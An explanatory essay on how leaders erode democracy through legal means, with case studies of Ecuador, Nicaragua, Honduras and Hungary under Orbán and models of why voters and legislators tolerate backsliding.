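Elite collusion does not always produce an autocrat. When party leaders divide offices among themselves and protect one another from prosecution, they take power away from voters but may keep it spread among several leaders. Indonesia's governing coalitions shared the spoils of office with President Joko Widodo but held him to two terms. In Nicaragua, by contrast, Daniel Ortega used deals with rivals to split the conservative vote, won the presidency in 2006 with 38 percent, and then brought the other institutions under his control.

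### Ecuador, 2007–08

Correa became president on 15 January 2007 with no legislators from his own party. Four parties that opposed his plan for a constituent assembly held 70 of the 100 seats in Congress, and the constitution contained no procedure for calling one. Machado Puertas (2008), in *Ecuador*, describes how he overcame these obstacles. The second-largest party apparently offered to support the assembly in return for control of the offices of the chief prosecutor and the comptroller, who audits public spending. It obtained both and then turned against the government, but the government won over the president of the Supreme Electoral Tribunal, whom the same party had nominated, and the tribunal called a referendum for 15 April.

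On 6 March the opposition in Congress voted to replace the tribunal's president. The next day the tribunal dismissed 57 legislators for obstructing the referendum. It relied on an article of the election law that made it the country's highest authority during an election and let it remove officials who interfered. Human Rights Watch (2007) found no credible legal basis for either side's action. Police surrounded Congress to keep the 57 out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *57 legislators kept out of Ecuador’s Congress*.

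Congress now had 43 members and no quorum. Later in March, 21 of the dismissed legislators' alternates defied their parties and took empty seats. Together with the 30 legislators from outside the old majority, they had 51 votes. Another 14 alternates took seats for the old majority, but that was not enough to regain control.

A criminal judge then ordered that the dismissed legislators be reinstated, and the electoral tribunal fired him. The Constitutional Tribunal at first let the dismissals stand (JURIST, *Ecuador constitutional court upholds removal of legislators*, 2007). But on 23 April, eight days after voters overwhelmingly approved the assembly, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the dismissals were unconstitutional and that most of the legislators should return. Correa called the ruling "illegal" and "shameless" (JURIST, 2007).

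Congress removed all nine constitutional judges the following day. It argued in its resolution that their term had expired in January, although the constitution gave them four-year terms and Congress had appointed them only in February 2006. By law, only impeachment could remove them. At the end of April another judge ordered the detention of 24 of the dismissed legislators for sedition, an order that Correa himself called ill-timed.

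These checks were weak before Correa took office. Congress had purged the constitutional court in 2004 and 2005, and Machado Puertas thinks party interest shaped the 2007 rulings more than law did. The public despised Congress, and few people protested on its behalf.

Correa's movement and its allies won 80 of the assembly's 130 seats in September. The movement had real popular support, with 69 percent of the vote for the national seats, but generous spending also helped. The government had raised a cash benefit for the poor from 15 to 30 dollars, and the electoral tribunal had to forbid it to campaign with public funds. Within a day of opening on 29 November, the assembly had taken over from Congress and replaced the chief prosecutor and the banking superintendent. In December it passed a tax reform. The referendum had given the assembly "full powers" to transform the state's institutions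 and write a constitution, but Machado Puertas argues that ordinary lawmaking lay outside its mandate.

Unlike Fujimori in Peru, Correa did not close Congress by decree, and he made little open use of force. Police guarded the doors of Congress. By mid-November, Correa had issued 28 emergency decrees in various policy areas, some of which let his government award contracts directly to the army and navy. Machado Puertas suspects that Correa was trying to win the armed forces' favour.

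The constitution that voters approved in 2008 helped Correa gain control over judicial appointments, and a 2011 referendum extended that control. In 2014 the Constitutional Court let him abolish term limits through a legislature that his party dominated, although the constitution seemed to require a referendum.

### Courts and the right to run again

Nicaragua's constitution barred presidents from serving consecutive terms or more than two in total. On 15 October 2009 President Ortega and other officials asked the Supreme Electoral Council not to apply the ban. It refused, so they went to the Constitutional Chamber of the Supreme Court, which ruled in their favour on 19 October. The constitution gave the National Assembly the power to appoint judges, but in January 2010 Ortega issued a decree that kept several judges in office beyond their terms, including two who had taken part in the case.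 The full Supreme Court upheld the ruling on term limits that September.

When Fabio Gadea, a rival candidate, challenged Ortega's registration for the 2011 election, the electoral council replied that Supreme Court rulings were binding. Officials who followed the constitution's text would therefore have been defying the country's highest court. Ortega won with 62 percent of the official count. He was still in power thirteen years later, when the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Caso Gadea Mantilla vs. Nicaragua* (2024) found that the Nicaraguan judges had tried to make an abuse of power look legal.

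Honduras had some of the strictest presidential term limits in the world. Its 1982 constitution allowed one four-year term, banned any amendment of that rule, and removed from office anyone who tried to change it. In 2009 soldiers flew President Manuel Zelaya out of the country after he pressed ahead with a vote on a constituent assembly, and Congress cited the ban on changing the limit to justify his removal. *Honduras* (Landau 2015) recounts how Congress, led by the National Party, replaced four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber in 2012 after they struck down a law on the police. Congress had no legal power to replace them. In April 2015 the new chamber abolished the term limit in a case brought by a former president and fifteen legislators from the same party (Landau 2015).

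The chamber hinted at a doctrine that lets judges strike down an amendment that violates a constitution's basic principles. But the Honduran limit was part of the original text, and Landau knew of no precedent for a court annulling an original provision. The chamber also argued that the limit violated voters' freedom of choice and free speech, and that it might have contributed to the crisis of 2009. Landau conceded that the clause punishing attempts at reform was badly drafted, but doubted that Honduras was better off with no limit at all.

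Bolivia's Constitutional Tribunal also relied on human rights. After voters rejected an amendment that would have let President Evo Morales run again, the tribunal held that he had a human right to seek a fourth consecutive term (Cerqueira, 2020, *Is there a Human Right to Indefinitely Run for Reelection?*). Bolivians elect the tribunal's judges, but only from candidates chosen by the legislature, which Morales's party controlled. In *The Threat to Latin American Term Limits*, Gedan and French (2025) find similar reasoning in El Salvador.

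The argument has some force, because a term limit does stop voters from choosing a candidate they may want. The Inter-American Court counters that a sitting president can exploit wide powers in a campaign, and that limits protect the chance of a change of government. In 2021, answering a question from Colombia, the court advised that the American Convention on Human Rights contains no right to indefinite re-election, according to MercoPress' *IACH rules presidential reelection not a human right* (2021). Colombia's Constitutional Court had used the doctrine on amendments in 2010 to block a referendum that would have let President Álvaro Uribe run for a third straight term.

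## Why do voters, legislators and oppositions let it happen?

Leaders who take the legal route need other people's cooperation at almost every step, and few of them start with overwhelming support. Poland's Law and Justice party won 37.6 percent of the vote in 2015, which gave it just over half the seats in parliament, according to Haggard and Kaufman. A few defectors from the party could have blocked its laws, and voters could have removed it at the next election. Researchers have proposed several reasons why legislators and voters so often go along.

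### Trading democracy for policy

The political scientist Milan Svolik argues that voters who value democracy may still support a leader who damages it, because they care about other things too. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America*, put this into a simple model. A voter likes a candidate less the further the candidate's policy is from the voter's own view, and the penalty grows with the square of the distance. The voter also subtracts a fixed amount if the candidate acts undemocratically. With a single policy issue, a voter sticks with an undemocratic candidate from their own side when

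a[(v − r)² − (v − o)²] > d

Here v is the policy the voter wants, o is the policy of their own side's candidate and r is the rival's. The weight a measures how much the voter cares about the issue, and d how much they care about democracy. The left side is what the voter gains in policy by staying loyal.

Suppose policies run from 0 to 10, a is 1 and d is 12. A right-leaning voter wants policy 7. If the candidates stand at 4 and 6, loyalty is worth 9 − 1 = 8, which is less than 12, so the voter defects. If they stand at 2 and 8, loyalty is worth 25 − 1 = 24, which is more than 12, so the same voter accepts the undemocratic act. The voter cares about democracy equally in both cases, but defecting in the second means accepting a much worse policy, 2 instead of 4.

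If voters' views are spread evenly along the scale, each candidate normally wins half the vote. When the candidates are close together, the right-hand candidate loses everyone between 5 and 8 if he acts undemocratically, which leaves him with 20 percent. When they are far apart, he loses only those between 5 and 6 and keeps 40 percent. If no voters were between 5 and 6, he would lose no votes. He may also gain some, because in Svolik's fuller model manipulation wins over voters who know little about politics (summarised in Grillo, Luo and colleagues, *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, 2024).

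Graham and Svolik tested the trade-off in 2018 on a national sample of 1,691 American voters. Each respondent made sixteen choices between two invented candidates for a state legislature, whose party, policies and personal details the researchers assigned at random. In some pairs, one candidate also took an undemocratic position, such as wanting to close polling stations in areas that supported the other party, or saying that the governor should ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed.

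Such a position cut a candidate's average vote share from 50 to 38.3 percent. The loss shrank as the comparison narrowed to contests more like real ones.

| Contests included | Share of vote lost (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11.7 | 10.0 to 13.5 |
| Democrat against Republican | 10.4 | 8.1 to 12.7 |
| Also excluding identical policy platforms | 7.3 | 4.3 to 10.4 |
| Also with the Republican to the Democrat's right on both policies | 3.5 | −2.6 to 9.5 |

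The often-quoted 3.5-point figure is imprecise. The true penalty in realistic contests could be zero or nearly as large as the average for all contests. Even a 3.5-point loss would change few results, because few American races are close. In 2016, a loss of that size could have changed the result in only about 5 percent of races for the House of Representatives.

Partisanship limited how much respondents punished undemocratic positions. When both candidates behaved democratically, 63.1 percent of respondents chose their own party's candidate. When that candidate took an undemocratic position, 54.8 percent still did, a loss of only about 13 percent of his supporters. Respondents punished a candidate more for wanting to prosecute journalists (16.1 points) than for wanting the governor to rule by executive order when legislators would not cooperate (10.5 points), although rule by executive order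 is much closer to executive aggrandizement. They punished adultery and underpaid taxes more than any of the undemocratic positions.

Graham and Svolik also found some evidence in a real election. The day before a 2017 special election in Montana, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Most of the state's absentee voters had already sent in their ballots, so the researchers could compare them with people who voted the next day. In the 87 precincts they studied, the assault reduced Gianforte's support among election-day voters by about 3.6 points. Voters in moderate precincts punished him most and those in strongly Republican precincts hardly at all, and he won the seat. Assaulting a reporter is not an attack on a constitution, but the pattern matches the model's prediction.

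The experiment is good evidence that voters make this trade and that polarization makes them more willing to make it. It is weaker evidence of how voters respond over several years to a leader they know, because respondents read only one line about a stranger.

### Small steps

A leader can also make the trade easier for voters to accept by splitting an act into smaller measures. The voter at 7 in the example above, choosing between candidates at 4 and 6, gained 8 from loyalty and refused an act that meant a loss of 12. If the leader splits that act into four measures, each a loss of 3, the voter may accept all four. This works only if the voter treats each completed measure as the new normal, because a voter who kept a running total would defect at the third measure, when the losses reached 9.

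Haggard and Kaufman think that many people do not add up a government's small departures from the law. They suggest that people base their expectations on the status quo, so a small departure soon looks ordinary and becomes the standard for judging the next. Leaders also keep their aims ambiguous, and the public may not notice that political competition has become unfair until it is too late to respond. Each weakened check also makes the others easier to attack.

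Haggard and Kaufman's data fit the mechanical part of their argument fairly well. In thirteen of their sixteen countries, scores fell for judicial independence, the freedom of civil society groups, media freedom and the independence of election authorities. In the countries that began early, such as Venezuela and Turkey, the decline went on for a decade or more. But democracy had declined in all sixteen countries, so the data cannot show that going slowly helped these leaders succeed. Some may have gone slowly because they faced resistance. Haggard and Kaufman offer the psychological part as a hypothesis.

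In *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities* (2023), Luo and Przeworski explain gradual decline without assuming that anyone is confused. Voters in their model value democracy only because it lets them replace a leader when someone better comes along. In each period, the leader can take a step that raises his chance of staying in office after voters have turned against him. That chance starts at zero and never falls. A challenger then appears, who may suit voters better than the leader or much worse.

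Suppose voters like the leader, and there is only a one-in-ten chance that the next challenger will be better. A measure that gives the leader a 20 percent chance of staying in office after losing an election then creates a 2 percent risk that voters will be stuck with him at that election when they prefer the challenger. They may reasonably accept this risk to keps his policies. But as such measures accumulate, his chance of surviving a defeat rises. If it is 20 percent, a leader whom voters reject three times in a row has less than a 1 percent chance of surviving all three elections. If it reaches 90 percent, he has a 73 percent chance, which leaves voters a 27 percent chance of removing him.

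Luo and Przeworski find two situations in which leaders backslide. In the first, which they call populism, voters find the leader so appealing that they knowingly let him entrench himself. In the second, polarization, voters oppose him whoever the challenger is, so he can stay in office only by undermining elections. Democracy survives between these extremes, when voters find neither side's politicians very attractive or very unattractive. Polarization poses a problem for oppositions because a leader who expects to lose whatever he does has no electoral reason to behave well.

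Venezuela's history fits both. Hugo Chávez won popular votes for many of his changes, and his successor, Nicolás Maduro, declared a state of emergency in 2016, after the opposition had won the legislature. But one country's history can't settle whether the public fails to see what is happening, as Haggard and Kaufman describe, or sees it and consents, as Luo and Przeworski describe. Graham and Svolik's respondents lend some support to the second view. In a survey one to three weeks before the experiment, the vast majority recognized the practices as undemocratic, yet many later voted for candidates who proposed them. Real leaders, however, rarely state their intentions as plainly as the candidates in the experiment did.

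### Waiting for others to move

People who object may still keep quiet if they expect to be alone. In a hypothetical 100-seat parliament, a ruling party holds 55 seats and needs 51 votes for a bill to pack the constitutional court. Ten of its deputies privately oppose the bill, and any five of them could defeat it by voting no. But a deputy who votes no alone cannot stop the bill, and the leader can drop him from the party's list at the next election. Each of the ten would vote no if he were confident that four others would join him, but if none of them is confident, all ten vote yes. In Ermakoff's account of the Centre Party in 1933, deputies similarly based their votes on guesses about what their colleagues would do.

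People can coordinate resistance to a coup more easily because everyone sees it at once and knows that others have seen it. Bermeo pointed out that gradual change provides no single moment when this happens.

Legislators also have their own reasons to go along. Grillo and colleagues describe a model by Hollyer and colleagues in which members of the leader's party face a similar trade-off to Svolik's voters. They could protect democracy by removing the leader, but if he is popular they would probably lose the next election and their policies with it. The more charismatic the leader, the less his party restrains him. In another model, by Howell and colleagues, legislators accept new executive powers because they may want the leader to have them in a future emergency. Refusing his next request does not revoke the powers they have already granted, so his authority can grow with each crisis.

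A party that expects to lose office one day may decline to rig election rules for fear that its rivals would do the same in return. Helmke and colleagues show that this restraint holds only when neither party can gain much by rigging and both can gain about equally.

Opposition parties also have to coordinate, and polarization makes that harder because parties that dislike each other must ask their voters to back a common candidate. When Venezuelans elected a constituent assembly in 1999, the opposition parties ran separate candidates and lost heavily to Chávez's coordinated alliance. In 2015 they agreed on joint nominations and won a supermajority in the legislature. Coordination probably helped, although Venezuela was also in a deep recession, which would have hurt the government anyway.

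Coordination failure is hard to prove directly because the official record doesn't show whether a deputy who voted for a bill supported it or would have voted against it if others had done the same.

### Regime uncertainty

Opponents have to agree that something is wrong before they can coordinate. Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution*, use "regime uncertainty" to mean disagreement among a democracy's defenders over whether the government threatens democracy itself and, if so, how soon. A law that weakens a court might be an ordinary policy that the defenders dislike, or one step in the government's plan to stay in power. Somer and McCoy divide the defenders into three groups.

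| Group | View of the threat | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| Cautioners | They see violations but no imminent danger to democracy | Normal opposition through parliament, courts and elections |
| Alarmists | They see an imminent danger | Extraordinary measures, such as impeachment, general strikes and civil disobedience |
| Strategic alarmists | They see a danger but doubt that the public agrees | Normal politics where possible, with protests or impeachment if needed, but no civil disobedience |

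Opponents of a government can hinder each other when they disagree about how to respond to it. In March 2025 Democrats in the US Senate had to decide whether to force a government shutdown, after the Trump administration had closed agencies Congress had created and withheld money it had approved. Their leader decided against it, which angered much of his party. In January 2026, after immigration officers had killed two American citizens in Minneapolis, the Democrats quickly united behind the threat of a partial shutdown. The party had come to agree over time, but an opposition that waits for agreement also gives the government more time. Turkey's opponents of Recep Tayyip Erdoğan split in a similar way over constitutional amendments in 2010.

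Some of this uncertainty is hard to avoid, because an aspiring autocrat can behave exactly like a politician who merely wants radical reform. Grillo and colleagues describe a model by Chiopris and colleagues in which both kinds of leader propose the largest change to institutions that voters will tolerate. Voters can protect themselves by rejecting any large change, but then they lose reforms they want. If they accept the change, even voters who are strongly committed to democracy may find out too late which kind of leader they have elected.

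Opposition leaders could warn the public, but they would take office if the government fell, so they also have a reason to raise false alarms. In a model by Miller, they sometimes do. A public that mobilizes very readily can make matters worse, because it encourages more false alarms and gives even a law-abiding leader reason to fear removal.

Warnings that an election is rigged can also keep the leader's opponents at home, because they may decide that voting is pointless. After Venezuela's opposition denounced the result of a 2004 referendum on removing Chávez as fraudulent, it struggled to get its supporters to vote in local elections later that year. In 2005 it boycotted the legislative elections at the last minute, and Chávez's party gained complete control of the legislature and, through it, of the Supreme Court. Turkish opposition politicians have mostly told voters that elections are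 winnable, although they admit in private how unfair the contest has become. Somer and McCoy think this may have slowed Turkey's decline, but it has not stopped it.

The Venezuelan case makes the risk credible but doesn't show how large it is. A boycott gives up seats regardless of its effect on morale, and supporters may have stayed home in 2004 simply because they had just lost.

### Withheld punishment

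Even opponents who agree on the danger may lose support by fighting it. Topaz (2026), in *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game*, models a population in which defenders protect democratic institutions, disruptors break their norms, and a "non-punishing public" tolerates the disruptors and penalizes defenders for confronting them. People switch behaviours over time, and any behaviour that brings more votes, approval or access to office than the average becomes more common.

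Topaz assumes that defenders would beat disruptors if they were the only two groups. He also assumes that disruptors can spread among non-punishers, and that defenders do worse than non-punishers even when there are no disruptors, because staying vigilant takes effort. The outcome then depends on whether non-punishers can spread in a population of mostly disruptors.

If they cannot, the three behaviours cycle. Defenders drive out disruptors, people then tire of staying vigilant and stop punishing, and disruptors return. Depending on the payoffs, the cycle either settles into a stable mixture of the three or its swings grow and the periods of disruption get longer.

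If non-punishers can spread among disruptors, the two may coexist and squeeze out the defenders altogether. This happens once the non-punishers' advantage among disruptors reaches

b / (1 + a/c)

where b is the defenders' advantage over disruptors, a is their disadvantage among non-punishers, and c is the disruptors' advantage among non-punishers. If all three equal 1, the threshold is 0.5. Defenders can therefore disappear even though their advantage over disruptors is twice as large as the non-punishers'.

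These results hold for an infinitely large population, in which no behaviour dies out completely. When Topaz simulated the circular case in finite populations where people only copied one another, disruption typically returned once or twice before everyone settled on a single behaviour. With 1,000 people, the defenders won in 73 percent of runs. Disruption kept coming back only when he let lost behaviours reappear, as they might when new people enter politics.

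The evidence for his assumptions is mixed. Besides Graham and Svolik's results, he cites an experiment in which people were more willing to accept norm-eroding policies when their own party held power. That gap more than doubled among respondents who were first asked to list ways the other party threatened them. Other studies found that extreme protest tactics reduced public support for a movement, and that uncivil television debate lowered viewers' trust in politics and made the opposing side seem less legitimate to them. However, nonviolent protest in the United States in the 1960s did not produce the electoral backlash that violent protest did, and none of this research shows that people resent lawsuits or parliamentary inquiries. Nobody has directly tested whether the same people excuse norm-breaking and punish confrontation, so the model shows how disruption could persist but does not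 establish that it persists this way.

### Voters who see no attack on democracy

Many of the leader's supporters would not describe their acceptance as a failure or a compromise, as all of these explanations do. Some judge him mainly by results, such as wages, public services or safety. Carothers and Hartnett (2024) report that Western policymakers and aid providers commonly blame backsliding on democracies' failure to deliver such benefits, which they believe makes voters lose faith in democracy and turn to antidemocratic politicians. Such politicians do have discontent to exploit. In June 2015, a few months before Law and Justice won power, 72 percent of Poles surveyed said they were dissatisfied with both the government and the political system.

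Other supporters think the leader is making their country more democratic. Chávez told Venezuelans that a corrupt elite had stolen their oil wealth, and Erdoğan's party presented its early measures as a fight against a "deep state" of unelected officials. Somer and McCoy accept that such complaints can be justified, and warn that opponents who rally to defend existing institutions may stop noticing their flaws.

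The trade-off model can explain voters who judge by results, since good economic management is one more benefit to weigh against democracy. It has more trouble explaining people who believe that democracy is improving, because they don't think they are giving anything up. Graham and Svolik partly addressed this by repeating their analysis with each respondent's own rating of how undemocratic a position was. The results barely changed, so disagreement about what counts as undemocratic explains little of the leniency they found. But they had deliberately worded the positions neutrally and given no justification for them, whereas a real leader would have offered voters one, such as a claim that the judges being targeted were corrupt.

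## Could Viktor Orbán make himself irremovable through law?

Viktor Orbán made himself very hard to remove, but not irremovable. His party, Fidesz, won four elections in a row from 2010 and used its majorities to rewrite Hungary's constitution, remake the courts and redesign the electoral system. In April 2026 a new party, Tisza, beat Fidesz under the rules Fidesz had written and won enough seats to amend the constitution alone. Orbán conceded quickly. The new prime minister, Péter Magyar, has since used those seats to remove officials whom Fidesz had appointed to long terms. Longtime critics of Orbán disagree about whether Magyar removed them in the right way.

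### What two-thirds of parliament could do

Orbán had governed from 1998 to 2002 and then lost two elections. By 2010 the financial crisis had bankrupted the country under the Socialists, and a leak had revealed that their leader had lied to voters about the country's finances. Fidesz won 53 percent of the vote, which the electoral law turned into 68 percent of the seats. Hungary's parliament has one chamber, and a single two-thirds vote there is enough to amend the constitution.

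The electoral law dated from 1989 and had always favoured the party that came first. In 1994 it gave the Socialists 54 percent of the seats for 33 percent of the vote, and their coalition held 72 percent. That coalition reassured the public by adding a clause that required four-fifths of parliament to approve a new constitution. But a two-thirds majority could still repeal the clause, and Fidesz did so. According to Scheppele's *How Viktor Orbán Wins* (2022), the new Fidesz government amended the constitution twelve times in its first year. It then unveiled a replacement drafted behind closed doors, gave parliament nine days to debate it and passed it on a party-line vote.

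The new constitution, the Fundamental Law, took effect in 2012 and reserved about 35 subjects for "cardinal laws", which only a two-thirds majority can change. Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary’s Constitution to dismantle Fidesz’s grip on power*, notes that these laws covered ordinary policy such as taxation and family policy as well as constitutional matters. A later government with a simple majority would have had to leave Fidesz's choices on these subjects in place.

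Fidesz also ended the rules that had given opposition parties a say in choosing constitutional judges, and it stopped the Constitutional Court from fully reviewing laws on public finance. A 2013 amendment barred the court from judging the content of constitutional amendments. In 2011 Fidesz cut short the term of András Baka, the head of the Supreme Court. A later head of that court, now called the Kúria, took office in 2021 after parliament changed several laws so he would qualify. He could appoint new judges to the Kúria and decide which judges heard which cases.

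In 2010 the government stopped state advertising in critical news outlets and threatened to end its contracts with private companies that still advertised in them. From 2011 a media council under Fidesz's control could impose ruinous fines. Orbán's friends bought many of the weakened outlets cheaply, and the state then resumed advertising in them. One owner, Lajos Simicska, turned his outlets against Orbán before the 2018 election but later handed his companies to loyalists. After that election, friendly owners donated more than five hundred outlets to a single foundation.

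### Officials who would outlast a defeat

*Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (Scheppele 2026) lists many of the long-term Fidesz appointees who were still in office when Magyar became prime minister. His own mandate runs to 2030.

| Office | Term due to end | Power over a new government |
|---|---|---|
| President of the republic | 2029 | Signs laws or refers them to the Constitutional Court |
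| Chair of the Fiscal Council | 2029 | One of three votes on the budget |
| President of the Kúria | 2030 | Influences who judges important cases |
| Head of the media regulator | 2030 | Can punish news outlets |
| Governor of the central bank | 2031 | One of three votes on the budget |
| Head of the State Audit Office | 2034 | One of three votes on the budget |
| President of the Constitutional Court | 2037 | Leads the court that can strike down laws |

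Three of these officials made up the Fiscal Council, which had to consent to the national budget. Another article of the Fundamental Law let the president dissolve parliament and call an election if parliament had not adopted a budget by 31 March. Two members of the council could therefore have vetoed the budget just before the deadline, and a loyal president could then have called an election less than a year after the new government took office. The threat would have returned every March. Tisza prevented this by abolishing the council's veto in July 2026.

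### How the electoral system magnified a lead

Fidesz introduced a new electoral system for the 2014 election. It cut parliament to 199 seats, of which 106 go to the winners of single-member constituencies and 93 to national party lists. Each voter casts one vote for a local candidate and one for a list.

The government drew the electoral districts in private and wrote their boundaries into a cardinal law. The smallest district had about 60,000 voters and the largest about 90,000, so a vote in the smallest counted about one and a half times as much as a vote in the largest. The large districts were mostly in left-wing strongholds. The research institute Political Capital calculated that if Fidesz and the left won equal numbers of votes, Fidesz would win ten more seats. Scheppele has since written that some rural districts had as few as 30,000 voters, but election observers found in 2022 that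 districts deviated from equal size by up to 33 percent, which is hard to reconcile with that figure.

Fidesz also abolished the second round of voting. Previously, if no local candidate won more than half the vote, the leading candidates faced each other again, and opposition voters could unite behind one of them. After the change, the candidate with the most votes won immediately, even with far less than half. In 2014 a divided opposition let Fidesz win 91 percent of the constituencies with 45 percent of the vote.

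The third change affected the list seats. Many mixed electoral systems help parties that lose locally by adding their losing candidates' votes to their national list. Hungary already did this. Fidesz added "winner compensation", which also gives the winning party's list every vote its candidate did not need to win. If a candidate wins by 400 votes to 200, the loser's list gains 200 votes and the winner's list gains 199, because 201 would have been enough.

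A simplified example shows how this can produce a two-thirds majority. Two parties contest 106 constituencies with 1,000 voters each, and each voter backs the same party in the constituency and list votes. Party A wins 90 constituencies by 570 to 430 and loses 16 by 440 to 560, so it has 55 percent of the vote. If only votes for losing candidates transfer to the party lists, A's list has 65,380 votes and B's has 86,360. Party A then gets 40 of the 93 list seats and 130 seats in all. With winner compensation, A's list also gains 139 votes from each constituency A won, and B's list gains 119 from each one B won. A now gets 44 list seats and 134 in all. A two-thirds majority requires 133 of the 199 seats, so A can change the constitution only because of winner compensation.

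Scheppele calculates that winner compensation gave Fidesz six extra seats in 2014, five in 2018 and six in 2022. Without them, Fidesz would have held 127, 128 and 129 seats, each a comfortable majority but short of two-thirds.

| Year | Winner | Share of vote | Share of constituencies | Seats | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 53% | – | Old system | 68% |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 45% | 91% | 133 | 67% |
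| 2018 | Fidesz | 49% | 86% | 133 | 67% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 83% | 135 | 68% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 54% | 88% (early count) | 141 | 71% |

Tisza won 141 seats in the 2026 election, up from 138 in the election-night count. Fidesz won 52 seats, or 26 percent, with 38 percent of the vote. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, calls the result a mirror image of 2022, with only the party names changed. If seats had been proportional to votes, Tisza would have had about 107, enough to govern but 26 short of a constitutional majority.

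Most of the rules helped whichever party came first, but the district map and the rules for voters abroad favoured Fidesz. Ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries, who had gained citizenship and the vote under Orbán, could vote by post, and about 95 percent of them chose Fidesz, while Hungarians who had emigrated since 2010 had to travel to an embassy or consulate. But the postal votes were worth only one to two and a half seats in each election from 2014 to 2022, and the estimate of the map's ten-seat advantage was based on a tied vote. Tisza led by about sixteen points and won across the countryside, where the small districts were.

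### Could Orbán have stayed indefinitely?

In 2022 Scheppele argued that Orbán could stay in power indefinitely as long as he had complete control over the electoral rules. She had good evidence, because he had changed the rules each time his opponents adapted. After a divided opposition lost in 2014 and 2018, the smaller parties needed to agree on one candidate in each constituency. A 2020 law then required any party with a national list to run candidates in at least 71 constituencies, up from 27, so parties that wanted separate lists would have had to compete with each other locally.

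Six parties, ranging from the centre-left to the formerly far-right Jobbik, responded by forming a single list. In November 2021 parliament let people register to vote in districts where they did not live, and more than 157,000 people registered to vote away from their legal residence. Fidesz had a database of its supporters and could have directed them to close contests. Nobody can measure the effect, because officials counted these ballots together with those of emigrants.

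The united opposition lost by twenty points. Its leader had received five minutes on public television, and Fidesz spent ten times as much as the opposition on political advertising. Orbán had also given pensioners an extra month's payment and frozen fuel and food prices, and after Russia invaded Ukraine he presented himself as the peace candidate. Local mayors also controlled public-works jobs, and researchers who studied the 2014 election found that workers faced dismissal if they did not vote for Fidesz.

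Most former Jobbik voters switched to Fidesz rather than support a coalition that included the left. Scheppele noticed in 2022 that Hungary had a conservative majority and no serious competition on the centre-right, but she saw no sign that conservatives would ever vote for such a coalition. Four years later, Magyar, a lawyer who had belonged to Fidesz for twenty years, offered them a conservative alternative to Orbán.

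Scheppele (2026), in *How Viktor Orbán Loses*, describes the electoral system as having a tipping point, at which a party that won enough of the countryside would gain a large bonus of seats. Magyar understood this from his years inside Fidesz and spent most of two years in rural Hungary, sometimes holding six or eight rallies in a day. Earlier opposition coalitions had rarely campaigned outside the big cities. Voters at his rallies also discovered how many of their neighbours wanted a change, which made them less afraid.

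The defeat does not quite refute her earlier argument, which depended on Orbán's control of the rules. In 2026 he still had the two-thirds majority he needed to change them. But the electoral system worked best for him against divided opponents, and once a single rival was well ahead, small adjustments were unlikely to save him. A proportional system would have limited Tisza's victory, but Orbán would have had to give up his own seat bonus before he knew he was going to lose.

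Orbán could also have tried to keep Magyar off the ballot or falsify the result. Scheppele writes that the security services infiltrated Magyar's campaign and that a loyal prosecutor pursued him over a minor offence. Magyar had immunity as a member of the European Parliament, which refused to lift it. Végh argues in *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy* that heavier repression or large-scale fraud would have destroyed the appearance of democracy that the government relied on and badly damaged an economy that depended on foreign investment.

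### Why Fidesz lost

Végh attributes Fidesz's loss of support to economic stagnation, poor government and increasingly visible hypocrisy. The economy helps explain why Fidesz was more vulnerable in 2026 than in 2022. Corruption is a weaker explanation for the timing, because it had been visible for years, but it mattered more once Magyar connected it to failing hospitals and low living standards. A 2024 scandal over a presidential pardon had also damaged Fidesz's claim to defend traditional morality.

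The opposition needed a single challenger under these rules, but that alone was not enough, since it had also united in 2022 and lost. Magyar could win over former Fidesz voters and didn't have to hold six parties together. Smaller parties stayed out of the race to avoid splitting the vote, and turnout rose from about 70 percent to 79 percent. His rural campaign probably also influenced the size of the victory, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the discontent that brought people to his rallies.

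Pressure from the European Union probably worked mostly through the economy. The EU began withholding funds in December 2022 over corruption and the lack of judicial independence, and Magyar promised to recover the money. That gave voters a practical reason to care about the courts. But Orbán governed for more than three years without those funds, so the pressure was not enough by itself to remove him.

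Végh also credits people who had spent years documenting electoral abuse. A film about vote-buying came out shortly before the election, and volunteers went to villages with a history of coercion to deter more of it. Independent news sites had survived on readers' payments, and police and army officials trusted them enough to tell them about abuses of power.

No study has measured how much each of these causes contributed, and a single election offers little to compare. Most likely, the economy made Fidesz beatable, while Magyar's background and campaign turned a possible narrow win into a constitutional majority. The size of the win mattered a great deal because with 120 seats, Magyar could have formed a government but would have had no power to change the cardinal laws, the Fiscal Council, or the hostile president and Constitutional Court. Poland's government, which has no constitutional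 majority, has faced similar obstacles since 2023.

### The amendments of June and July 2026

Magyar's first bill ended a state of emergency that Fidesz's deputies had kept renewing since 2020. On 15 June, parliament amended the constitution to limit prime ministers to eight years in office over a lifetime. Past years count, so the amendment excludes Orbán, who has served twenty. According to the Washington Examiner's *Hungary changes constitution to ban Viktor Orban reelection* (2026), Orbán mocked it as the "Lex Orbán". The amendment also limits Magyar to one more term.

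President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz's majority had elected in 2024, signed that amendment but refused Magyar's demands that he resign. The government then drafted a much larger amendment, the seventeenth since the Fundamental Law took effect, and gave the public five days to comment. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026), a human rights group that had opposed many of Orbán's changes, welcomed the aim but asked for more time. Parliament passed the amendment on 13 July.

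One sentence in the amendment ended Sulyok's term. The government announced that it would begin proceedings to remove him if he refused to sign the amendment or sent it to the Constitutional Court. He signed and left office, saying he had no choice, as The Irish Times' *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026) reported. Scheppele had expected him to resist and warned of a constitutional crisis.

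The speaker of parliament took over his duties. Magyar had promised broad consultation on a successor but publicly favoured the chess grandmaster Judit Polgár before it began. *Magyar's first 100 days in office*, an analysis by the Polish research centre OSW, links this mistake to Tisza's first fall in the polls. Tisza eventually nominated Baka, the judge whose term Fidesz had cut short in 2011. The new president will serve until a new constitution takes effect, or for five years at most.

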